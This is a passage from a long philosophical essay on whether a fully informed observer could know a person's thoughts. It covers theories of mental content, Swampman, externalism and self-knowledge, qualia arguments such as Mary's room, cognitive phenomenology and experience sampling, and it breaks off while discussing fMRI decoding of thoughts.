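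The fully informed observer knows what liquid flows from the taps and which sounds doctors make about which joints. If the content of a thought depends on the brain and on facts like these, she has all the facts it depends on. But she also has countless facts that make no difference, and a theory of content is supposed to provide a way to pick out the ones that matter.

### What the observer should look up

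Fred Dretske answered in 1981 that the observer should look for information. A tree's rings carry information about its age because, in normal conditions, the tree would not have that many rings unless it was that old. Similarly, the observer should find out what must be true of Ana's surroundings when a particular state occurs in her brain.

This account makes it hard to explain how Ana can be wrong. If gin in the kettle would produce the same brain state as water, then the state reliably goes with water or gin. It would seem to mean "water or gin", and Ana would not be mistaken when a kettle of gin produced it. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add that causes come in chains, so a state caused by a dog is also caused by the light from the dog and by the image on the retina. Dretske first suggested that the content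 becomes fixed while a person is learning, when a teacher can correct her mistakes. But if gin would also have produced the state during the lessons, it is not clear why the lessons exclude gin from the content.

Fodor's own solution was to ask which causal connections depend on which. Gin makes Ana think of water only because water does. If water stopped having this effect, gin would too, but if gin stopped, water would still have it. The observer should therefore work out what would happen if each connection were broken. This gives the right result for gin, but it leaves open what makes one connection depend on the other, if not that Ana already means water.

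Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander instead use biological function to explain what a thought is about. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is how earlier hearts kept animals alive. A heart that stops pumping still has that function but fails to perform it. In the same way, a brain state can have the function of indicating water and still occur when there is no water. The observer therefore has to study what the mechanisms in Ana's brain did for her ancestors. Humans did not evolve with kettles, so for a thought about a kettle the observer would look at Ana's own past and how learning reinforced a response that led to tea.

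Others hold that a state gets its content from how it is used, above all from the inferences Ana makes with it. From "There is water in the kettle" she infers that the kettle will be heavy and that she can make tea, but not that the water will burn if she lights it. The observer could find many of these connections in her brain. But Twin Ana makes the same inferences, so connections inside the head would not distinguish thoughts about water from thoughts about XYZ. Some philosophers therefore include in a state's use the things outside the head that prompt these inferences and that result from them. Lewis's constraints on interpretation similarly start from how a person's states fit together with what she perceives and does.

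### What a frog sees

These theories disagree even about an animal as simple as a frog. A frog snaps at passing flies because certain cells in its visual system respond when something small and dark moves across its view. It will also snap at a small dark pellet. The frog's state might be about a fly, about food, or about a small dark moving thing. In an ordinary pond, one object usually fits all three descriptions. But snapping at the pellet is a mistake if the state is about a fly, and not if it is about a small dark moving thing.

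| What the state is about | Snapping at a pellet | Snapping at an edible beetle | Snapping at a poisonous fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Mistake | Mistake | No mistake |
| Food | Mistake | No mistake | Mistake |
| A small dark moving thing | No mistake | No mistake | No mistake |

In the pond, the information the frog's state carries doesn't single out one object, because the state correlates fairly well with flies, small dark things and food. Fodor's test favours small dark things. If flies turned white, the frog would ignore them and still snap at dark pellets, but if it stopped responding to small dark things, it would miss flies too. Millikan looks at the systems that use the state. Snapping kept the frog's ancestors alive only when what they swallowed was nourishing, so on her account the state is about food. Neander looks at the system that produces the state. That system evolved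 to respond to small dark moving things, so on her account the state is about those. The use theory is hard to apply here because a frog does so little with the state apart from snapping.

The fully informed observer would learn nothing more by watching the pond, because she already knows how the cells work, what the frog's ancestors ate and what would happen with white flies. She lacks a reason to prefer one theory, and no list of physical facts includes that. There may also be nothing that settles the matter, which is easy to accept for a frog. Ana's case should be less open. If somebody shows her a cardboard kettle, she can pick it up, find that it won't hold water and say that she was wrong. This shows that her thought was about a kettle and not about anything kettle-shaped.

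### A thinker without a past

If what a thought is about depends on evolution or learning, a physical replica of a person that formed by chance would have no thoughts, which many people find absurd. Ruth Millikan's *On Swampkinds* quotes the story Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. The replica moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson said that this Swampman could not recognise Davidson's friends, since it had never met them, and he did not see how it could mean anything or have any thoughts.

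Suppose lightning made a replica of Ana in her kitchen. The replica would fill the kettle, burn her hand on it and complain. According to Fodor's theory, she would have thoughts at once, because the theory relies on what would happen if various connections were broken, and that doesn't depend on how she came about. A theory based on use has the same result. But if thoughts require a history, she would not even believe that the kettle was hot.

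Davidson is persuasive that his replica could not recognize his friends. Ana's replica has never met Ana's brother Rui, so it is odd to say that the replica remembers him. It is much harder to deny that the replica thinks something in front of her is hot. A defender of the view that thoughts need a history can reply that all real thinkers have a past, and that a theory of how actual brains represent things need not cover an accident that will never happen. But if a past is only how thinkers in fact get the contents of their thoughts, it is not clear why nothing else could provide them.

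According to Landau and Keren, Nicholas Shea accepts that a newly made Swampman's states would have no settled content, but thinks they could acquire it as Swampman dealt with his surroundings and learned from success and failure. On this view, the replica of Ana might have thoughts about the kettle after some practice with it. This makes it easier to accept that content depends on history, though her first scream would still express no belief.

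### Whether Ana knows what she is thinking

If the content of Ana's thought depends on her taps and neighbours, it may seem that she can't know it by looking inwards. Paul Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, compares her to someone whose coins all look the same but are worth five cents or ten depending on which mint made them. That person couldn't tell what a coin was worth by looking at it, however closely. Yet Ana doesn't work out what she is thinking from evidence about her surroundings. Boghossian treats this as a paradox, because he accepts that people know their own minds but cannot see how they do it.

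One might answer that knowledge doesn't require ruling out every possibility. Someone can know that he is holding a dime without checking that it isn't a perfect forgery, if there are no forgeries around. Likewise, Ana has no reason to worry about Twin Earth. Boghossian therefore imagines that somebody moves her between the two planets while she sleeps, leaving her on each long enough for her thoughts to come to be about the local liquid. She notices nothing, but it is now a real possibility that her thoughts are about the other liquid, and she has no evidence against it.

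Burge had offered a reply in 1988, and *Burge on ‘basic self-knowledge’* (2004), a set of lecture notes, quotes its main passages. To judge "I am thinking that there is water in the kettle", Ana has to think that there is water in the kettle, so the judgement makes itself true. Because the judgement contains the thought it is about, both concern water if she is on Earth, and both concern XYZ if she has been on Twin Earth for years. She therefore cannot attribute the wrong thought to herself.

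Boghossian objects that this covers very little. It leaves out Ana's judgments about what she believes or fears, because she can judge that she believes or fears something without believing or fearing it. It also leaves out her knowledge of what she thought a moment ago, which is the kind of self-knowledge people most often rely on. He also doubts that Burge's cases are knowledge. If Ana later learns about the journeys and someone asks her whether she was thinking about water or XYZ on a certain Monday, she can't say. He argues that if she has forgotten nothing, she can't have known on that Monday either.

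That last step is doubtful, because people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A man who knows that he was given a real dime may stop knowing it when he hears that the town is full of fakes. Ana may also have lost the concept of water during her years on Twin Earth, in which case she could no longer think what she used to know. But the objection about scope stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* also reports that some critics doubt whether a person in Ana's position understands her own thoughts well enough to know them. Burge's judgement is a little like "I am here", which is true whenever somebody thinks it, even if she is lost.

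Other critics worry that externalism would let Ana prove that water exists without observing anything. She could do so if she can tell by reflection that she is thinking about water, and a philosopher can tell her that only people who live among water can think about it. The usual answer is that the Twin Earth story doesn't show that water has to be nearby for someone to think about it. A chemist on a dry planet might come to think about water by working out that such a molecule was possible.

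An observer who had followed Ana's journeys would know which of the two liquids her thought was about, though Ana herself would not. Externalists generally concede that she can't work this out by reflection. She keeps her special access to the thought that there is water in the kettle, but anyone who thinks of a mind as closed to everyone except its owner should find it odd that the observer knows more than she does on this point.

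### What the two Anas share

Ana and Twin Ana both reach for the kettle when they want tea, and the same thought seems to explain why. Philosophers who want to keep something of the traditional view say there is a kind of content, called narrow content, that depends only on what is inside the thinker. Content that varies with the surroundings is called wide content.

David Chalmers has proposed that a narrow content is a mathematical function, a rule that assigns one wide content to each environment. Ana's state is about H2O if the clear liquid in the taps and rivers is H2O, and about XYZ if the liquid is XYZ. The same rule fits her double's brain.

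If this is right, an observer who sees only the brain could be like the stranger with the family's note, who can work out what it would mean under each possible cipher but not which cipher the family uses. The observer might learn that Ana thinks the kettle contains the clear stuff people drink, whatever that is. To learn this, she would need to know how Ana's brain is disposed to respond to light and sound, and a few seconds of neural firing would not be enough.

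It is harder to say whether the function from environments to contents that she would know is a thought, since it isn't true or false, as "There is water in the kettle" is. One could try to state the narrow content as a description, such as "the clear liquid that comes out of taps". But the meaning of "tap" also depends partly on how other people use the word, so Burge's argument applies again.

Narrow content may not solve the problem about self-knowledge either. Boghossian points out that, on the usual accounts, an inner state has its narrow content because of the other states it tends to cause. Nobody can tell what a state tends to cause by inspecting it for a moment, even one in her own mind.

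### Rainey on mind-reading machines

The debate has recently entered law and ethics. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect neural data, and campaigners elsewhere have called for "neurorights" to protect people from machines that read minds. Stephen Rainey (2025), in *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content*, argues that these campaigners have misdescribed the danger. If content depends on the world outside the brain, he says, no device can read thoughts from brain data alone. He accepts that scientists can predict what people are thinking, but wants to call this "mental state prediction". He thinks it harms people by reducing them to streams of data, and that protecting the data would be enough.

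Some details of Rainey's argument are wrong. In his version of Burge's example, a man called Donald believes that he has gout and not arthritis. This is false where he lives, because gout is a kind of arthritis, but it would be true in a community that used "arthritis" for every joint inflammation except gout. Rainey says that Donald's belief would become true if he moved to that community. On the usual externalist view, it would stay false, at least for a long time, because he would keep his old concept of arthritis.

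The obvious reply to Rainey's main argument is that the machine's operator can learn about the surroundings. Externalism rules out reading thoughts from the brain alone, but actual operators always have other information. The operator knows that Ana lives on Earth, where there is water, and which language she speaks. If Ana calls a salad leaf "chicory", the operator can find out where she grew up. Everyone relies on this sort of background when listening to other people, and they still learn what those people think.

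Rainey writes that identifying a person's thoughts without knowing her social and linguistic background would be "a tall order". Even with that knowledge, he adds, examining her brain may not be enough. He cites a proposal by Andy Clark and Chalmers that a notebook someone relies on can be part of her memory. But an observer can read the notebook too, and more easily than the memories in her brain.

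He also says that words are there on a page to be read, whereas it isn't clear that content is there in the brain. But the meaning of a word isn't on the page either. A thief who steals a diary needs to know its language to read it, yet nobody would say that he had merely predicted its contents.

Rainey's recommendation to protect brain data may still be good, and he says that prediction can be intrusive. His argument works best as a warning about error. An operator who assumes that everyone uses words as she does may confidently report that a patient fears arthritis, when he actually fears whatever his own community calls "arthritis".

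## Whether thought has a felt side, as pain and colour do

When Ana burns her hand on the kettle, it hurts, and she also thinks that the kettle is hot. Many philosophers believe that an observer could know everything about Ana's nerves and still not know how the burn feels. If they are right, the observer may have the same problem with Ana's thoughts. This would happen if thinking had a feel of its own, or if thoughts got their content from experiences that have one.

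### A bat, a tomato and a burnt hand

Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, held that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. Most bats find their way by shrieking and listening for echoes, and none of our senses works like that. Nagel pointed out that if we imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in our mouths and hanging upside down in an attic, we learn only what it would be like for us to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat.

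He allowed that one person can say truly what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough for the first to take up the second's point of view. Similarity comes in degrees, so a blind person who finds objects by tapping a cane might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like. A human observer should therefore be good at telling what Ana's experiences are like and bad at telling what a bat's are like, even if she knows as much about the bat's brain as about Ana's.

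Nagel thinks the method that has worked for the rest of nature does not suit experience. A Martian who cannot see could still understand lightning, because there is more to lightning than how it looks to us, and scientists learn more about it by ignoring how it looks. But what we want to understand about an experience is how things are for the subject, so ignoring that takes us further away. Nagel thinks we don't yet understand how physicalism, the view that everything is physical, could be true, though he does not conclude that it is false. In the same way, someone who locks a caterpillar in a safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later has good reason to believe that one became the other, without any idea how.

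Frank Jackson drew the stronger conclusion, with a story he first told in 1982. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and television. She knows all of physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, including what causes what and what function each brain state has. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, sets out the argument in three steps, which come to this:

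1. While she is in the room, Mary knows every physical fact about other people.
2. When she leaves, she learns something about other people that she did not know.
3. So some facts about other people are not physical facts.

The second step concerns other people because Mary's own experience of red is no problem for a physicalist. Before she left the room she had never seen red, so she had no such experience to know about. But other people had been seeing red all along, and Jackson thinks she will realise that she had missed something about them. He also denies that she could have worked it out in the room by reasoning harder. If he is right, even a fully informed observer with perfect logic, like Mary, could not derive how the burn feels to Ana.

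Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, thinks that intuitions like this one reveal something about our understanding, not about what exists. He compares pain with heat. Once we know how moving molecules make mercury expand and do everything else we expect of heat, nothing about heat is left to explain. Discovering that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, would explain how a burn makes Ana pull her hand away, but not why the firing feels the way it does. Levine calls this the explanatory gap, and pain might still be the firing of C-fibres despite it.

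But Levine adds that we could never find out exactly which physical state pain is. Suppose we meet aliens with hydraulic nervous systems, who wince and complain as we do when certain valves open inside them. Pain may be only the firing of C-fibres, in which case the aliens do not feel it. Or it may be either firing C-fibres or open valves, in which case they do. Ana's case fits both hypotheses, and the aliens would complain in the same way under either, so no evidence could settle which is right.

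### What Mary gains

According to *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* in The Philosophers' Magazine, philosophers have published more than a thousand papers on what Mary did or didn't know. Jackson later became a physicalist.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains the ability to imagine, remember and recognise red, much as someone who learns to ride a bicycle gains a skill without discovering a fact. On this view, an observer who has never been burned may be unable to imagine Ana's pain but still knows every fact about it.

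Jackson answers that Mary might remember a lecture about whether we can ever know other minds. She would then wonder whether she knows what other people see when they look at tomatoes, or is generalising from one case. Her abilities would be the same whatever she decided, so she must be wondering about something other than her abilities. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* adds that Mary needs to know what red is like before she can have the relevant abilities, so that knowledge cannot consist in them.

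The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* describes an example from Martine Nida-Rümelin that makes the ability reply look weaker still. Marianna goes from a black-and-white room to one with abstract paintings and furniture in arbitrary colours. She now knows how red and blue look, and can presumably imagine and recognise them. But she has never seen the sky, and if somebody shows her four coloured slides, she may wrongly guess that the sky looks to other people the way the red slide looks to her. When she goes outside, she learns how the sky looks to them, and it is hard to call that knowledge an ability.

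Marianna could have found out sooner with a brain scanner. If she compared her own brain as she looked at each slide with the brains of people looking at the sky, she would pick the blue slide. She would be assuming that similar brains have similar experiences, which is not among the physical facts in her records. Anyone who has been burned could learn about Ana's burn in the same way. Few people would object to the assumption when both brains are human, but it is harder to accept for Levine's aliens.

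Most physicalists prefer to say that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. The Encyclopedia explains this with the example of John, who is in Amsterdam but thinks he is in Venice. He has also forgotten that he is John, so he may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he realises "I am in Amsterdam", he gains knowledge, but many philosophers would say that it concerns a fact he already knew. Similarly, Mary knew that people who look at tomatoes are in a certain brain state, and she now has a new concept of that state, which comes from being in it herself. If this is right, the observer's records already include the fact that Ana is in pain, but the observer may not recognise it as a fact about pain.

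An essay for IAI, the website of the Institute of Art and Ideas, argues that a neuroscientist looking at a brain state has an experience of her own, and there is no reason why it should resemble the experience she is looking at. That explains why a brain in pain does not look painful. It doesn't close Levine's explanatory gap, since someone who has felt a burn and also studied the nerves still cannot see why those nerves should produce that feeling.

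Daniel Dennett denies that Mary learns anything. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he has her captors hand her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object. She sees the trick at once, because she had worked out in advance exactly how blue and yellow things would affect her. Dennett thinks we expect her to be surprised only because we can't imagine knowing all the physical facts. He is right that we can't, but Mary could also catch the trick by noticing her reactions to the banana, and that would not show that she knew how blue looks while she was in the room.

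### Teaching Mary about tea

Paul Churchland objected that Jackson's argument would refute dualism too. Someone could give Mary black-and-white lectures about non-physical qualia, and she would still learn something when she left the room. Jackson answered that black-and-white lectures could teach her all of physics, because physics can be learned without seeing colour, but could not teach her everything about qualia.

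His answer suggests a way to test whether thoughts are like colours. Suppose Mary has never drunk tea, and a lecturer tells her what it is, where it grows and how Ana's family make it. Mary can then know that Ana thinks there is tea in the pot. With her first cup she would discover how tea tastes, but she would hardly say she had only now realised what people were thinking about when they thought about tea. It seems she could also learn to think about kettles, water and lateness from lectures.

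Other thoughts fail the test. The Encyclopedia distinguishes two ways of believing that the sky looks blue to other people. Mary can believe it in her room because her friends have told her so, but she can't yet have the belief that Marianna forms outside, which depends on knowing how blue looks. If Ana looks at the sky and thinks that her new kettle is the same colour as that, Mary can know which kettle and sky Ana is thinking about, and the wavelengths of light involved, but may not fully grasp the thought. Any gap that exists for experiences also exists for thoughts like this one, but not necessarily for a thought about water in a kettle.

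Philosophers who explain content by function and causal connection, as Lewis, Dretske and Millikan do in different ways, can easily account for the contrast. If Ana's thought is about water because of what it is connected with and what it leads her to do, a fully informed observer has those facts on record, however the thought feels. Nagel leaves room for this view, since he says we could ascribe intentional states to robots that behaved like people even if the robots experienced nothing. In 1995 David Chalmers drew a related distinction between the "hard problem" of why there is experience at all and the "easy problems" that an account of mechanisms could solve, such as how we discriminate between things and report our own mental states. An observer might then know everything Ana thought about her burn without knowing how it felt. The observer would still face the arguments about rabbits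 and quus, which don't concern feelings.

Dennett thinks neither thoughts nor feelings have a part that is hidden from an outside observer. In "Quining Qualia" (1988), he describes two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who no longer enjoy the coffee they have tasted for six years. Chase says it tastes the same as ever but he has stopped liking that taste. Sanborn says his sense of taste has changed, and he would still like the old flavour. Either man may be wrong, because his memory of the old taste may have altered, and he can't check it by taking another sip. A physiologist might be able to tell whether a man's taste buds or his judgements had changed, and would sometimes find that both had. Dennett sees no further fact about how the coffee tastes that only Chase could know.

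The story is persuasive that an observer might well know more than the taster about how a taste compares with one from six years earlier. But Chase's bad memory gives him no reason to doubt that the coffee tastes some way to him now, which is the fact Mary was supposed not to know.

### Content that depends on experience

Other philosophers think that without consciousness there would be no content. John Searle argued for this in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). We always think about things under some aspect, so Ana can want water without wanting H2O. Searle held that neither her behaviour nor her brain cells, as a scientist describes them, could settle which she wants, since whatever gets her one gets her the other. He thought that the difference exists in her conscious thought, and that her unconscious beliefs have content only because her brain can make them conscious.

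Searle dismisses the evidence from behaviour too quickly. A fully informed observer would know that Ana may hesitate if told the glass contains H2O, and that she has never mentioned hydrogen. Searle can answer that the observer must first interpret Ana's words, which raises Quine's rabbit problem again. But then his argument depends on indeterminacy, and someone who thinks Lewis's constraints can resolve that indeterminacy has no need to appeal to consciousness.

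In *First-Person Intentionality*, Georgalis builds on Searle's view with an example about imagery. Someone asks him to picture his grandmother, then asks how he knows the picture is of her. Georgalis thinks the question makes no sense, because he formed the picture to be of her. It may look more like a neighbour and still be of her, just as a bad sketch of her is still a sketch of her. Unlike other people, he does not have to infer whom he is picturing.

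In another example, Georgalis draws a diagram of the battle of Borodino, with Xs for Napoleon's troops and Os for those of the Russian commander, Kutuzov. He then wonders what Kutuzov would have done in Napoleon's place, and the Xs now stand for Kutuzov's troops. The diagram has not changed, but he knows what the Xs now represent without having to think about his own thinking.

Georgalis calls what he knows in this way "minimal content", and says that it is invisible to anyone who studies minds only from outside. But his examples don't quite establish that. If the picture is of his grandmother because he set out to picture her, an observer who could identify his intention would know whom the picture was of. Identifying the content of an intention is no easier than identifying the content of an image, but the example doesn't show that it is impossible. Georgalis also denies that minimal content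 is a feeling, so although he ties content to the thinker's point of view, his theory doesn't imply that thoughts share the problem about pain.

Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in a 2002 essay that much of what our mental states are about is inseparable from what it is like to have them, and that what they are like depends only on what is inside us. If so, a brain in a vat with the same experiences as Ana would have mental states with many of the same contents as hers. According to Pautz, Horgan and Tienson thought it self-evident that experience depends only on what is inside us. Pautz thinks this needs evidence and that scientists have found some, because the pains, smells and colours people experience follow the processing in their brains more closely than they follow the external properties that trigger it. This evidence is about sensations, and a similar conclusion about thoughts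 would need separate evidence.

Pautz argues that experience limits what a person can believe. He imagines Karl, a hungry early human without a language, eating vanilla ice-cream for the first time and loving it. Karl's brain contains inner sentences of the kind Fodor described. For ten seconds they get scrambled, so that his "belief box" contains a sentence meaning that the ice-cream tastes bitter and disgusting, and his "desire box" contains one meaning that he will have this disgusting stuff in his mouth. Together these sentences would still make him eat, and he goes on eating and tasting the ice-cream as before. On the version of Fodor's theory that Pautz considers, Karl has suddenly acquired a false belief and a crazy desire. It seems obvious that he has acquired neither and still believes the ice-cream tastes good.

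An observer who had learned Karl's inner script would therefore misread him for ten seconds. The case is a strong objection to the view that beliefs are inner sentences with fixed meanings. It is a weaker argument that consciousness is what matters, because Lewis's principle of charity also rules out a belief and a desire that make no sense given Karl's evidence. Pautz can reply that Karl's evidence is the sweet taste itself, so charity already relies on facts about experience. A defender of Lewis would then have to say what Karl's evidence is without mentioning how anything tastes.

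In another of Pautz's examples, Karl has a detector in his brain that produces the inner symbol for "167 things are behind me" whenever there are exactly 167 things behind his head. The symbol carries accurate information and makes him walk forward, but he has no idea what is behind him and can't think about an exact number that large. Pautz concludes that Karl doesn't believe there are 167 things behind him.

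Pautz criticises Horgan and Tienson's approach too. He says its supporters must do more than declare that experience explains content. In his own account, experiences come first and depend on the brain, and interpretation of the kind Lewis proposed then helps settle the content of everything else. Angela Mendelovici, in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018), also gives experience a limited role. She thinks what is present to us in thinking is often rather thin, and much of the rest comes from what we are disposed to take ourselves to mean.

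If any of these philosophers is right, an observer who couldn't tell what Karl was experiencing might also be unable to tell what he believed. How badly she would fail depends on how much she needs to know about his experience. To rule out the scrambled interpretation, she needs to know that the ice-cream tastes good to him. She could learn that from his brain if it resembled the brains of people who had told her what they liked, even if she had never tasted ice-cream herself.

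### Whether Mary would know that he means plus

In 2012 Philip Goff combined Mary with Kripke's sceptic about addition. This time Mary studies a man who is listening to someone speak.

1. The man hears a sentence with the word "plus" in it and understands it. Part of his experience is hearing the word as meaning plus.
2. Conscious experience depends only on what is happening inside the head at the time.
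3. Mary knows all the physical facts about the inside of his head. So if it is a physical fact that he hears the word as meaning plus, she knows it.
4. But she can't tell from those facts whether he hears it as meaning plus or quus.
5. If she had access to his experience, she would know that it was plus.
6. So there is a fact about his experience that is not physical.

Physicalists usually explain content by causes in the outside world or by a state's history. The second step of Goff's argument rules this out for the content of an experience. If understanding is something we experience, and experience is in the head, then what is in the head must by itself determine whether we mean plus or quus.

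Many physicalists would also object to the second step. Some think that seeing a colour is partly a relation between the brain and a coloured surface, and they could say something similar about hearing a word with understanding. Goff's Mary observes only the brain, so the fact she doesn't know could be an ordinary physical fact about the man's surroundings or his past.

We can avoid this objection by supposing that Mary knows every physical fact, inside the man's head and outside it, and also how everything looks, sounds and feels to him. Anyone who is sure that understanding has a feel of its own will probably say that she would still be missing some fact about his understanding. But that fact might be only how it feels to understand "plus". If Lewis or Williams is right about interpretation, she could already have worked out that the man means plus, so she would know the content of his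 thought without knowing how it feels.

The fifth step is doubtful for a different reason. Kripke argued that nobody can work out from a feeling what 68 and 57 add up to, and the experience of hearing a word lasts less than a second. Goff's supporters have to say that this experience already contains the meaning, unlike a tingle, which someone could interpret in several ways. They may be right, but this comes close to saying that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact that nobody can explain.

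If thinking does have a feel, one of the replies to Jackson faces a problem. Physicalists who say that Mary gains a new concept of a fact she already knew have to explain that concept in physical terms. This looked possible when having a concept seemed to mean being able to recognise and infer certain things. But if part of having the concept of red is how it feels to think with it, they have to explain that feeling too. They could appeal to another special concept for that feeling, but the same problem would arise for that concept.

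### Listening to the news in French

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson gave the best-known argument that thinking has a feel. Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listen to the news in French. Much the same sounds reach them both, but their experiences are very different. Strawson says this is because Jacques has an experience of understanding and Jack does not.

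Sceptics such as Jesse Prinz agree that Jack's and Jacques's experiences differ but attribute the difference to sensation, imagery and emotion. Jacques hears separate words where Jack hears an unbroken stream of sound. If the news is about a flood, Jacques may picture brown water in a street, feel alarmed, and say something to himself about his sister's house, while Jack mostly feels bored.

Horgan and Tienson used sentences that can be understood in two ways while sounding the same, such as "Visiting relatives can be boring". Someone can hear it first as a remark about going to see an aunt and then as a remark about having her to stay. The sound is the same both times, but the imagery may differ, since the listener may picture a long drive the first time and a guest on the sofa the second. A pure case would require two occasions on which everything sensory was the same and only the understanding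 differed. This is hard to check, because a faint image is hard to tell from no image.

David Pitt (2004) argues from self-knowledge that thought has a felt side. When Ana thinks that there is water in the kettle, she knows immediately, without inference, that she is having that thought and not another. She can tell pain from an itch because they feel different. Pitt says that she could not tell her thoughts apart in this direct way unless each had a distinctive feel, and that this feel is what makes it the thought it is.

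Levine, among others, has replied that Ana can know what she is thinking without relying on how it feels. Her brain might produce the belief that she is thinking about water whenever she is thinking about water, as reliably as Pitt requires. Burge's explanation doesn't depend on how the thought feels either, because on his account the judgement "I am thinking that there is water in the kettle" contains the thought it is about. Pitt can say that these explanations leave out how the thought is present to her, but whether they do is the point in dispute, so he can't use it as a premise.

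His proposal also has an awkward consequence if the feel of a thought depends only on what is inside the thinker. Ana's thought about H2O and Twin Ana's thought about XYZ would then feel the same, so the feel couldn't be what makes Ana's a thought about H2O. It could at most fix the narrow content that the two women share.

If each thought has its own feel, it is also odd that people can say so little about it. Someone who knows what red is like can pick it out, compare it with orange and imagine a red bus. Few people could say how understanding "plus" feels different from understanding "minus", apart from how the words sound. This may only mean that such feelings are faint. This difficulty makes Lewis's reply less plausible for thinking than for colour, since learning how a thought feels seems to bring few new abilities. But it also gives the sceptic a reason to doubt that there is anything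 to learn.

### Thoughts at the sound of a beep

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has tried to find out what is in people's minds at ordinary moments. In his method, descriptive experience sampling, participants carry a beeper that sounds through an earphone at random times during the day. They write down what they were experiencing just before each beep. Within about a day, an interviewer goes through the notes with them, asking open questions and trying not to suggest answers.

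Participants sometimes describe a definite thought that had no words, images or other symbols in it. Hurlburt calls this unsymbolised thinking. When her beeper sounded, a participant he calls Abigail was wondering whether her friend Julio would pick her up in his car or his pickup truck. She was sure she was wondering this, but she had not been saying anything to herself or picturing Julio or either vehicle.

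In 2008 Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt published a study that sampled ten moments from each of 30 college students. Unsymbolised thinking occurred in about 22 per cent of the moments, inner speech in about 26 per cent and visual imagery in about 34 per cent. A single moment could include more than one of these. The students differed greatly, and some never reported any unsymbolised thinking.

If the reports are accurate, the sceptics can't explain every conscious thought by inner speech and imagery. Psychologists were already disputing such reports in the early twentieth century. Trained observers in Würzburg reported thoughts without images, but those in Edward Titchener's laboratory at Cornell found faint images and bodily sensations where the Germans had found none. Neither side could show that the other was wrong, and the dispute helped to discredit introspection.

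Hurlburt's method avoids some of the problems of that period, because participants do no set task and report on a moment that has just passed. He also says that many are surprised to find themselves describing such thoughts, which suggests that they are not just reporting what they expected. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who debated the method with him in a 2007 book, remains doubtful. Schwitzgebel has pointed out how much people's reports of their own experience can follow fashion. In a 1942 American study, about seven in ten students said that they rarely or never saw colours in their dreams. When he put the same question to students some sixty years later, fewer than two in ten said so. Dreams are unlikely to have changed that much, so many people in at least one of the groups were quite likely wrong.

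Peter Carruthers has suggested that people who report wordless thoughts may be interpreting themselves without realising it. Abigail knew that Julio was coming and that he had two vehicles, so she could easily have guessed that she had been thinking about which one he would choose. She might also have had a few words in her head and forgotten them before she picked up her notebook. A single report can't rule out either possibility, however careful the interview.

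If Abigail's report is accurate, it shows that she knew what she was wondering without any words or pictures to go by. It does not show that her wondering had a feel of its own. Pitt would say that she knew what she was wondering by how the thought felt, and Levine that she needed no feeling to know it. On either view, an observer who searched her brain only for inner speech and images would have missed what she was thinking.

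## Decoding thoughts from human brain recordings

An observer who wanted to know what Abigail was wondering could record her brain activity many times, note what she was seeing or thinking each time, and let a computer find which patterns of activity went with which notes. The observer would not have to decide in advance whether to look for words, images or something else. Neuroscientists have worked in roughly this way since about 2000. They call the resulting statistical model a decoder because it predicts a label, a picture or a sentence from recorded brain activity.

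### Training and testing

Most of these experiments use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity. The scanner divides the brain into many thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and records a number for each. Suppose we keep only two voxels. While Ana looks at faces, their values are 8 and 3, or 7 and 2. While she looks at houses, their values are 2 and 6, or 3 and 7. If we plot each pair as a point, the face points lie in one corner of the graph and the house points in another, and a computer can draw a line between them. A new recording with values of 6 and 3 falls on the face side, so the decoder predicts "face". Real decoders do the same with a separate dimension for every voxel.

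Researchers test a decoder on recordings they did not train it on, since a program could get the training examples right just by storing them. They compare its accuracy with chance, which is 50 per cent for two equally common labels.

*Can we read minds by imaging brains?* (Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs, 2022) describes a simple decoding experiment. People look at faces and houses in random order and press a button when a picture repeats. The decoder then labels new recordings from the same people correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. The example is loosely based on a landmark 2001 study by James Haxby and colleagues, which used pictures of faces, houses and various other objects.

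In 2008 Kendrick Kay and colleagues built an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a picture. To identify which photograph someone was looking at, they predicted the activity for every photograph in a set and chose the one whose prediction was closest to the recording. This worked for photographs they had not used to train the model. The same method works with words. The encoding model in *High-level visual representations in the human brain* takes any written sentence, such as "A plate of spaghetti", and predicts the activity the participant would show on seeing a picture with that caption.

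Tomoyasu Horikawa and colleagues applied decoders to dreams in 2013. Volunteers fell asleep in the scanner, and the researchers woke them repeatedly to ask what they had been seeing. The decoders had been trained on scans of the same volunteers looking at pictures while awake. They predicted, better than chance, what kinds of things the volunteers would report from their sleep, when there was no picture that an observer could also see.

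### Sentences from a slow signal

In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues moved from decoding labels to decoding continuous text. Stephen Rainey, who later argued from externalism that no machine can read thoughts from brain data alone, discusses their experiment at length in *Rights and Wrongs in Talk of Mind-Reading Technology* (2024). Rainey explains why the task looked impossible. A burst of nerve activity makes the fMRI signal rise and fall over about ten seconds, and in that time an English speaker says more than twenty words, so each brain image mixes the effects of all those words.

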